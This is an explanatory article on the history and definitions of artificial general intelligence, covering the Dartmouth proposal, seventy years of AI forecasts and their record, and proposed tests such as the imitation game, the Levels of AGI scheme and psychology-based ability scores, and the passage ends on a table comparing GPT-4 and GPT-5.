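# Is general artificial intelligence still out of reach after seventy years?

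## What the goal is and what "out of reach" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with intelligence about as broad as a person's. Most software does one kind of job, whereas an ordinary adult can follow a conversation, keep accounts, learn a new trade and find the way around a strange town. Researchers have worked towards such a machine since the 1950s. In 2026 they disagree about whether one already exists, whether one will exist soon, and whether one is possible at all.

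### The aim of 1955

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The plan was for ten people to study the subject at Dartmouth College for two months in the summer of 1956. They would work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for the higher functions of the brain,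 but they thought the greater obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

The Dartmouth project was a plan for intelligence as a whole. The roboticist Brooks (2018) recalls in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the world then had only a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory for running programs. He also notes that the proposers neither defined human intelligence nor argued that machines could have it. The ambition was older, since the British mathematician Alan Turing had written in 1948 and 1950 about building a thinking machine. But the Dartmouth project gave the field its name, and people usually count the field's age from the summer of 1956, as Dartmouth did when it announced its *"What Must Remain Human?"* conference for October 2026, seventy years on.

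### Narrow AI, general AI and the term AGI

Most of the programs the field went on to produce do one kind of task. Pennachin and Goertzel (2007), in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, called this "narrow AI" and gave chess, medical diagnosis, driving and algebra among their examples. They contrasted it with a program that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains", and added that such a program must learn on its own and build later skills on earlier ones. A chess program doesn't meet this standard however well it plays, because its skill at chess doesn't help it read a map.

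People do not have unlimited range either. Pennachin and Goertzel observed that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. So "general" here means roughly human breadth, which is much narrower than ability at everything. Researchers have also proposed stricter definitions, and a system can meet one but not another.

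By 2007 the broad aim had gone out of fashion. According to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online guide that the computer scientist Wang still updates, several ambitious early projects failed, and mainstream research gradually turned to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s.

The term AGI then arose twice, independently. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They would not have to be conscious or work as a brain does. Around 2002 Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, were looking for a book title to replace "Real AI", which Goertzel thought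 too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel explains in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the editors disliked "strong AI" because it unfairly implied that everyone else's systems, even the chess computer Deep Blue, were weak, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. The book came out in 2007, followed by a yearly conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang writes that many researchers in this group see AGI as simply the original AI with a "G" added.

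Brooks rejects the suggestion that the field had given up on general intelligence. He says it was always the goal, and that researchers spent decades writing programs that reasoned about stacks of imaginary blocks because their tools allowed progress there on problems that matter for human-level intelligence. The disagreement is partly about words, since Pennachin and Goertzel described what people worked on from day to day, and Brooks described what they hoped it would lead to. But they also disagree about whether solutions to isolated subproblems add up to a mind. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted it, because the best way to build one ability by itself is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. If they were right, decades of narrow successes were less progress toward general intelligence than they appeared to be.

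### General and superhuman

The range of things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) gives two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, were barely articulate, but people could ask them about almost any subject.

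Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, a machine well above the human level. This confusion can lead someone who expects superhuman skill to deny that a machine with human breadth is AGI. It can also lead someone impressed by one superhuman feat to call a machine AGI when it can do little else. Both mistakes are easy to make with recent systems because their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these abilities "jagged". In July 2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, but models at the time often failed to count the objects in a picture.

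### Rules written by people

There are two main ways to build AI. In the first, people work out what a program needs to know and write it down as rules. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had several hundred of them. Under one rule, roughly, if an organism was gram-negative (a result on a standard staining test), was rod-shaped and grew without oxygen, there was suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belonged to the group Bacteroides. A separate part of the program chained the rules together, so that the conclusion of one could serve as a condition of the next.

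Anyone who knows the subject can read such a rule and see how the program reached its answer, but somebody has to think of every rule. This is manageable for blood infections, but for general intelligence it means writing down common sense. Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out to do this in the mid-1980s, with trained staff typing everyday knowledge into a computer in formal logic. The project expected to need at least a million facts. Some twenty years in, Pennachin and Goertzel judged that Cyc had produced a useful store of knowledge, but one that covered only a small part of what a mind requires.

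Other researchers tried to write down a general method instead of the knowledge. The General Problem Solver, an early program, repeatedly split a goal into smaller goals until each was simple enough for a rule of thumb. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing from them, so Pennachin and Goertzel did not count its problem-solving as general.

### Networks that learn from data

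The second way is to let the program find patterns in examples. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), likens ordinary software to a recipe that the computer follows. Machine learning works from examples instead, so it suits tasks that nobody can describe step by step, such as recognising what a photograph shows.

The usual tool is a neural network, which consists of many simple, connected units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection has a strength, or "weight". A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. At first the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. A training program then feeds in an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts each weight slightly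 in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Nobody specifies which features the network should detect, but in a network for images, the first layers of neurons typically come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to faces or whole objects.

This approach dates back to at least 1955, when McCarthy and colleagues listed "neuron nets" third among their topics. Theoretical results discouraged many researchers at the end of the 1960s, interest revived in the 1980s, and the present boom began around 2010, once developers had vast amounts of data and much faster computers. Networks are also far larger now. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield worked with a network of 30 neurons, each connected to every other, for a total of 435 connections. His computer couldn't handle a network of 100 neurons. Large language models can have more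 than a trillion adjustable numbers.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text. In this stage, known as pre-training, developers feed the network text from across the internet and adjust its weights so that it gives the actual next word a higher probability. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label it by hand. The network needs some geography to continue "the capital of Peru is" correctly, so it learns facts as well as grammar. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a "base model" that continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

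Developers therefore train the model further, sometimes on examples of good answers in a chosen field. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can depend on which of several answers people preferred or, in mathematics and programming, on whether a checker found the answer correct.

More recently, developers have trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once gave a sugar cube as its answer. One that worked through the clues first compared a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle with the lines of the riddle, then chose the coffee bean.

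A model by itself still only produces text. To turn it into an agent that can act, developers add a harness, which is software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a file for notes. After a user states a goal, the model writes a command. The harness carries it out and adds the outcome to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness stops it. An agent can use this process to search the web, write and test software, or buy things online. The same model may do well in one harness and badly in another, so an agent's results depend on both the model and the harness.

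### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls general AI "out of reach" may mean that nobody has reached it, that nobody will reach it soon, or that nobody ever can. The third claim implies the other two, but it doesn't follow from them. The first doesn't imply the second either. Nobody had flown a powered aeroplane by 1900, but the Wright brothers flew one in 1903.

Whether anyone has reached AGI is a question about the present, and answering it takes a definition and tests of existing systems. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Two veterans of AGI research who spoke to Musser disagree. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet to learn what it knows. Goertzel says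 that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Test results alone will not settle whether general AI is still out of reach, because Bach and Agüera y Arcas could accept the same scores and still disagree. Bach cares about how efficiently a system learns, and Agüera y Arcas cares about how open-ended its uses are. Goertzel's first complaint counts against Astra only if an AGI must do better than people. The objection that Astra lacks a creative spark is stronger, because people have one.

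"Not soon" is a forecast, so it needs evidence about what existing systems lack, how fast researchers are closing the gap, and whether that pace will hold. Brooks made such a forecast in 2018, warning journalists not to come back in ten years to ask where the promised AGI was. Brooks argued that thousands of researchers had worked on the problem for 62 years, and that scientists still could not simulate much of the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, although they knew how every one was connected. Those are good reasons to think the problem is hard, but weaker reasons for a date, because the slow progress came from the methods available at the time, and a new method can change the pace. Optimists also have a history of predicting dates that turned out to be wrong.

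"Never" needs a different kind of argument, one that identifies something general intelligence requires and shows that no machine can have it. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated their work like an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. They replied that well-established physical laws count against perpetual motion, but no known science counts against AGI. Failure would not establish such a law, however many years it lasted. A more modest version of "never" holds that the laws of nature permit such a machine but that nobody could ever afford to build it. That claim would need evidence about costs.

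It also matters which machines an argument covers. Wang notes that many people now treat AGI and language models as the same thing. A proof that a network trained only on text must fall short of AGI would not apply to robots, hybrids of rules and networks, or designs that nobody has thought of yet.

People combine the three claims in different ways. Brooks in 2018 held that AGI did not exist and was not coming soon, and called it a very hard goal, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. Pennachin and Goertzel in 2007 admitted no approach had yet succeeded, but thought somebody might succeed within ten years and saw no barrier in principle. Anyone who now calls AGI imminent likewise accepts that it has not been reached and rejects the other two claims. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks it is already here, has to reject all three.

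## Seventy years of predictions and what they show

### The first forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create. He spoke for himself and Allen Newell, and the lecture was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. In the same period, a computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle, in a "visible future", the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds,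 but gave no date for this.

Simon and Newell had a few programs to point to. One, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. Others played checkers fairly well, designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications, or composed counterpoint in the style of Palestrina. According to Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor – Reply*, the mathematician Richard Bellman considered the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

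Bellman was right about the timing. Chess took forty years instead of ten and, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), vastly more powerful computers. The date for the theorem depends on which theorems count as important. Computer models influenced psychology, though most of its theories never became programs. The music prediction is hard to score because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to be satisfied.

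Simon's best-known forecast dates from 1960, though people usually quote it from his 1965 book on automation. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. But comparative advantage concerns which jobs are profitable to automate. Simon still thought machines would be able to do every job by 1980, and that forecast was wrong.

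The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science around 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains enough errors to make his denial believable.

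Part of the optimism came from chess. According to a history of the period that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. If so, solving one hard problem would make all the others solvable. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 42% thought adult human-level systems would take more than 50 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 27% within 20 years.

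### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Also in 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Machine translation had received enormous sums and produced little of use. Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, and handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach". The best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player. Some respected scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He gave more weight to those who thought it unrealistic to expect a general learning system with a large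 store of knowledge in the twentieth century.

He blamed the combinatorial explosion above all. Chess shows how it works. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. A program that examines every sequence of *n* moves must consider about 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. For six moves, that is about 729 million sequences in chess and roughly 118,000 in checkers. Each additional move in chess multiplies the work by thirty, so a computer thirty times as fast can look only one move further ahead. The same problem affects programs that search for a proof by trying every permitted step, or that try combinations of facts from a growing store.

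Programmers coped by adding heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities a program should ignore. These worked only where people had put in detailed knowledge of the problem. A chess program's method of scoring positions, for instance, came entirely from human players. Lighthill argued that the intelligence in such a program was human and that the computer contributed speed and reliability.

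John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth project, thought Lighthill had missed the point. He replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (McCarthy) that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that how to represent knowledge in a program was a research problem in its own right. He conceded that the inventors of some supposedly universal problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates and been wrong. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would rise above amateur level by 1978, and he lost.

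The report led British universities and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. In the United States, the government had already cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical review in 1966, and the defence research agency cut its AI spending around 1973. Histories often call this slump the first "AI winter", though Muehlhauser found that they disagree about its dates, and one of them treats 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

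### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Because programs seemed to work only when they contained a lot of knowledge, researchers tried putting in more. Expert systems, such as the medical program MYCIN, applied rules that programmers had drawn from specialists. Some paid for themselves. R1, which configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement was about useful narrow programs and had little to do with human-level AI. Researchers were still nervous about it. At a 1984 panel where the phrase "AI winter" originated, the moderator, Drew McDermott, warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

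Japan's Fifth Generation project was more ambitious. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran it from 1982 to 1992 with about 100 young engineers and ¥54.15 billion (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). The engineers used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. They built machines that did this on many processors at once, with 512 in one model. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's information-processing society, describes the result as the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge. But Tech Monitor reported that when the ministry closed the project, it admitted that it had not produced computers that solve problems by inference as people do. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the work, said that critics had called it reckless at the start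 and were now complaining that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals" (*New York Times*, cited on a San José State University page).

The rules in expert systems were probably a bigger obstacle to matching human thought than the speed of inference, since the machines could draw inferences quickly. Expert systems are brittle, meaning they can perform well on the cases their rules cover and fail badly just outside them. A doctor who meets an odd case can fall back on ordinary knowledge of people, bodies and accidents, but a program with several hundred rules about infections can't. Cyc, the attempt to type in common sense by hand, did not fill this gap.

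Experts also had trouble stating what they knew. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, cites an explanation from the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. Beginners follow explicit rules, but much of an expert's skill is tacit knowledge, which they use but can't put into rules. When experts try to spell it out, they usually fall back to a lower level of performance, and that poorer version goes into the program.

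Hardly anyone published a date for general AI during the years of expert systems or the decade before them. Muehlhauser mentions a collection of published forecasts that contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, made between 1971 and 1992. All three forecasters extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate for the brain.

### Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

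IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. McCarthy had expected master-level chess to require a program that could recognise "chess ideas", such as how a particular pawn and rook work together. Deep Blue relied far more on evaluating huge numbers of positions. Faster hardware and better pruning let it search deeply enough to win despite the combinatorial explosion.

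This undid the old hope that chess would lead to the core of human intelligence. A machine can play great chess in a different way from people, so its skill doesn't show that it has the general intelligence people were thought to need for the game. Papert had made a related point in 1968, when he warned that people's impressions of how their own minds work are no guide to how a machine must do the same job.

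IBM's next landmark, Watson, had a much broader task. In 2011 it beat the two most successful players of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz whose clues range over history, science and sport and often depend on puns. Watson worked without an internet connection, from 200 million pages of stored information, and won more than three times as much money as either opponent. IBM then set out to turn it into a medical "super-doctor". Some of the projects closed and others failed badly, according to Fjelland, and the work produced assistants for routine tasks. Although the quiz covered many subjects, it had tested Watson on one kind of task, giving short answers that somebody already knew.

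In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Go has far too many possible games to search the way Deep Blue searched chess, and strong players often judge a position by feel, saying only that it has "good shape". AlphaGo's neural networks learned from examples and practice how to judge positions and suggest promising moves, without programmers defining good shape for them. As a result, the program had to examine only a tiny part of the tree of possible moves.

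Fjelland argues that advances in narrow AI are not advances in general AI. That is fair for Deep Blue, whose chess knowledge was useless for anything else, but less convincing for AlphaGo. He grants that AlphaGo showed computers could handle tacit knowledge, one of the things that had held back expert systems, at least in the simplified world of a game. DeepMind also used the same general approach on Atari video games. So a landmark can be evidence of progress towards general intelligence when its method works on other problems, but a winning score alone doesn't show such progress.

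Systems that learned from examples were still brittle. Fjelland reports that DeepMind's game-playing system could not adapt to changes in its environment. Another network, built at the University of Washington, distinguished huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, but only by detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures.

### Language models and forecasts that were too late

In 2020 Fjelland judged that researchers had not come much closer to general AI, and the Conversable Economist thought the future Simon had described was still a long way off. Over the next three years language models began to answer questions on almost any subject. They also avoided the obstacle that had held back Cyc, because they learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. They are less brittle than earlier systems, since they can usually give a sensible answer to a question their developers never foresaw,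 but their uneven performance shows that some brittleness remains.

The speed of progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised the public and, according to the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, most experts. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' forecasts for particular tasks with what happened. They had expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They had also expected good answers to open-ended questions in 2026, and these came in 2022. But they had expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and the table still listed that as undone. The same experts were too cautious about language and too optimistic about handling cloth, so expert forecasts do not always err on the side of optimism.

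Progress had overtaken sceptics before. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus stated that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He argued that AI was close to a boundary, and that significant progress on tasks such as chess would require a different kind of computer. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that his sentence had described existing programs and was not a prediction. Papert answered that this left the location of the boundary unclear. He argued that either Greenblatt's program was a significant advance and Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place, or it did not count because it was no world champion, in which case Dreyfus was asking for more than ordinary human ability.

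Papert was a partisan, and he criticised Dreyfus harshly. Muehlhauser, who read Dreyfus's 1965 report half a century later, found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct and impressive in hindsight. He adds that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed in the style of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus identified real weaknesses in rule-based programs but wrongly assumed that later programs would share them. Lighthill made much the same mistake about handwriting and speech, which computers now recognise routinely, but he was right to expect no general system before 2000.

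Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, was more careful. In 1961 he doubted that computers of the existing kind would be efficient at recognising patterns or translating languages. He suggested that these tasks might need a machine in which no single component has a simple job and groups of components work together, which is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, and interest in them did revive in the 1980s.

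### What past failure proves

The argument from this record is that today's forecasts of general AI deserve little trust, because well-informed people have confidently predicted it for decades and been wrong, and today's forecasters are in much the same position.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the main attempt to measure the record. It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint where someone had given a range. The predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 classed as expert, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory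 that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by group. The share that placed AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The tendency to predict AI in "about twenty years" therefore remains after the correction, but it is strongest among people who had chosen to work on AGI or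 write about the future.

That habit is a good reason to distrust a date backed only by the forecaster's feeling. If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all say twenty years, the number probably has little to do with the state of the technology. But the record is thinner than the phrase "decades of failed forecasts" suggests, so it is a weak basis for any stronger conclusion. Of the 65 individual forecasts Muehlhauser examined from the collection, 18 came from one circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, 23 from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five from the earliest AI scientists. A small group made the famous failed forecasts, mostly between 1957 and 1973, and after that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

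Counting failed forecasts also can't show whether general AI is close or impossible. Until somebody builds one, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, and no forecast with a later date can yet be right. The record would therefore show only failures on the day before success, just as it would if success never came. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found broader problems with forecasts of ten years or more on other subjects. Many were too vague to score, and he concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

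Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers questions about AI that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting site, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. An earlier analysis of 64 resolved questions on the site found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated the speed of progress. This counts against the idea that people who forecast AI are bound to be wildly optimistic, though it doesn't show that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

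Individual successes don't settle the question either. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews describes acquaintances who staked their careers on AI. He thought this was a bad bet at the time and now says it succeeded spectacularly. But he picked these people because they had succeeded, just as critics of AI pick Simon and Minsky because their predictions failed.

Whether today's forecasters are repeating Simon's mistake depends on what kind of progress they are predicting. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress from more work and money, from insight, which needs an idea nobody has had yet. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but they are much worse at predicting when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis will be solved. Simon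 and Minsky expected to reach general AI by extending the programs they had, but it needed new methods and far larger computers. Anyone who gives a date now has to show that the remaining work is mostly grind. A sceptic who says general AI will take many decades is also making a forecast, and has to show that a missing idea will be slow to arrive.

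## What would count as general intelligence

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI without knowing what would count as AGI, and the standard "about as broad as a person's" is too loose to settle whether a particular system qualifies. Researchers and companies have proposed stricter standards, but these measure different things, such as how well a machine passes for a person, how much paid work it could do, or how it scores on tests that psychologists wrote for people.

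### The imitation game

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to come across as the human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing meant the test to be broad, since an interrogator can ask about almost anything.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators chatted with a person and a model side by side for five minutes. They judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Guessing would give 50%, so they could not reliably tell either model from a person. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23% of its games, which shows that they were not simply guessing.

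The models did this well only with detailed instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang and didn't know much about the world. Without the persona, they won 36% and 38% of their games. Jones and Bergen don't think this matters much, because being able to take on a role easily is part of what makes a model flexible.

A bigger problem is that interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was also one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence; a very intelligent machine would fail if it answered every question honestly.

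### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition depends on what a machine can do rather than how it works, and wages offer a rough measure of the value of work. But "humans" could mean average workers or specialists, and "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) suggest that OpenAI did not intend to include it, citing the closure of the company's robotics division in 2021.

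They also object to the definition for two reasons. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. And law or custom could keep a machine from taking a job it is able to do, so a definition should be based on ability rather than adoption.

Profit is a worse measure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered counting a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, a test most people would fail.

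### A score over all possible tasks

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new information and a numerical reward.

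In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

Their formula adds up an agent's success in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, and μ (mu) is one environment.
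- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
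- Σ (sigma) means that the products are summed over all environments that a computer could describe, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights favour agents that try simple explanations first. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. A polynomial that gives 58 next also fits those four numbers, but it is a less reasonable guess because it is more complicated.

Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and the machine is useless in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter show that a very simple program would score higher by keeping a table of the reward each action had earned and usually repeating the best one.

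Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore tried to approximate the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the preference for simplicity as a basis for the formula. The scale has no threshold for AGI, so it can be used to rank agents but not to determine whether any of them has reached AGI.

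### Levels of breadth and skill

Legg, Morris and others at Google DeepMind later proposed a more practical scheme, the Levels of AGI. It separately rates how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
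| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles include only people who have the skill. To be competent at written English, for instance, a system has to match the median of adults who are literate and fluent. A general system must reach its level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but it doesn't need a body. It doesn't need to be conscious either, which sets aside the philosopher John Searle's question of whether a programmed computer could really have a mind. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the closest match for most earlier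 definitions.

They did not give a list of tasks or a pass mark, though, and their guidance is hard to apply to an uneven system. They write that a system is not an AGI at a given level if it fails at something people can typically do, but also that an AGI probably wouldn't have to pass every task. A model that did almost everything well but couldn't count the objects in a picture would fail by the first rule and might pass by the second.

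*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) extends the DeepMind work. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each system would get a profile showing where it falls among those adults on each faculty. But many of the faculties still lack good tests, including learning, attention and social cognition.

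### Tests from psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill at using them. To measure this, they score ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research into which mental abilities tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

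| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

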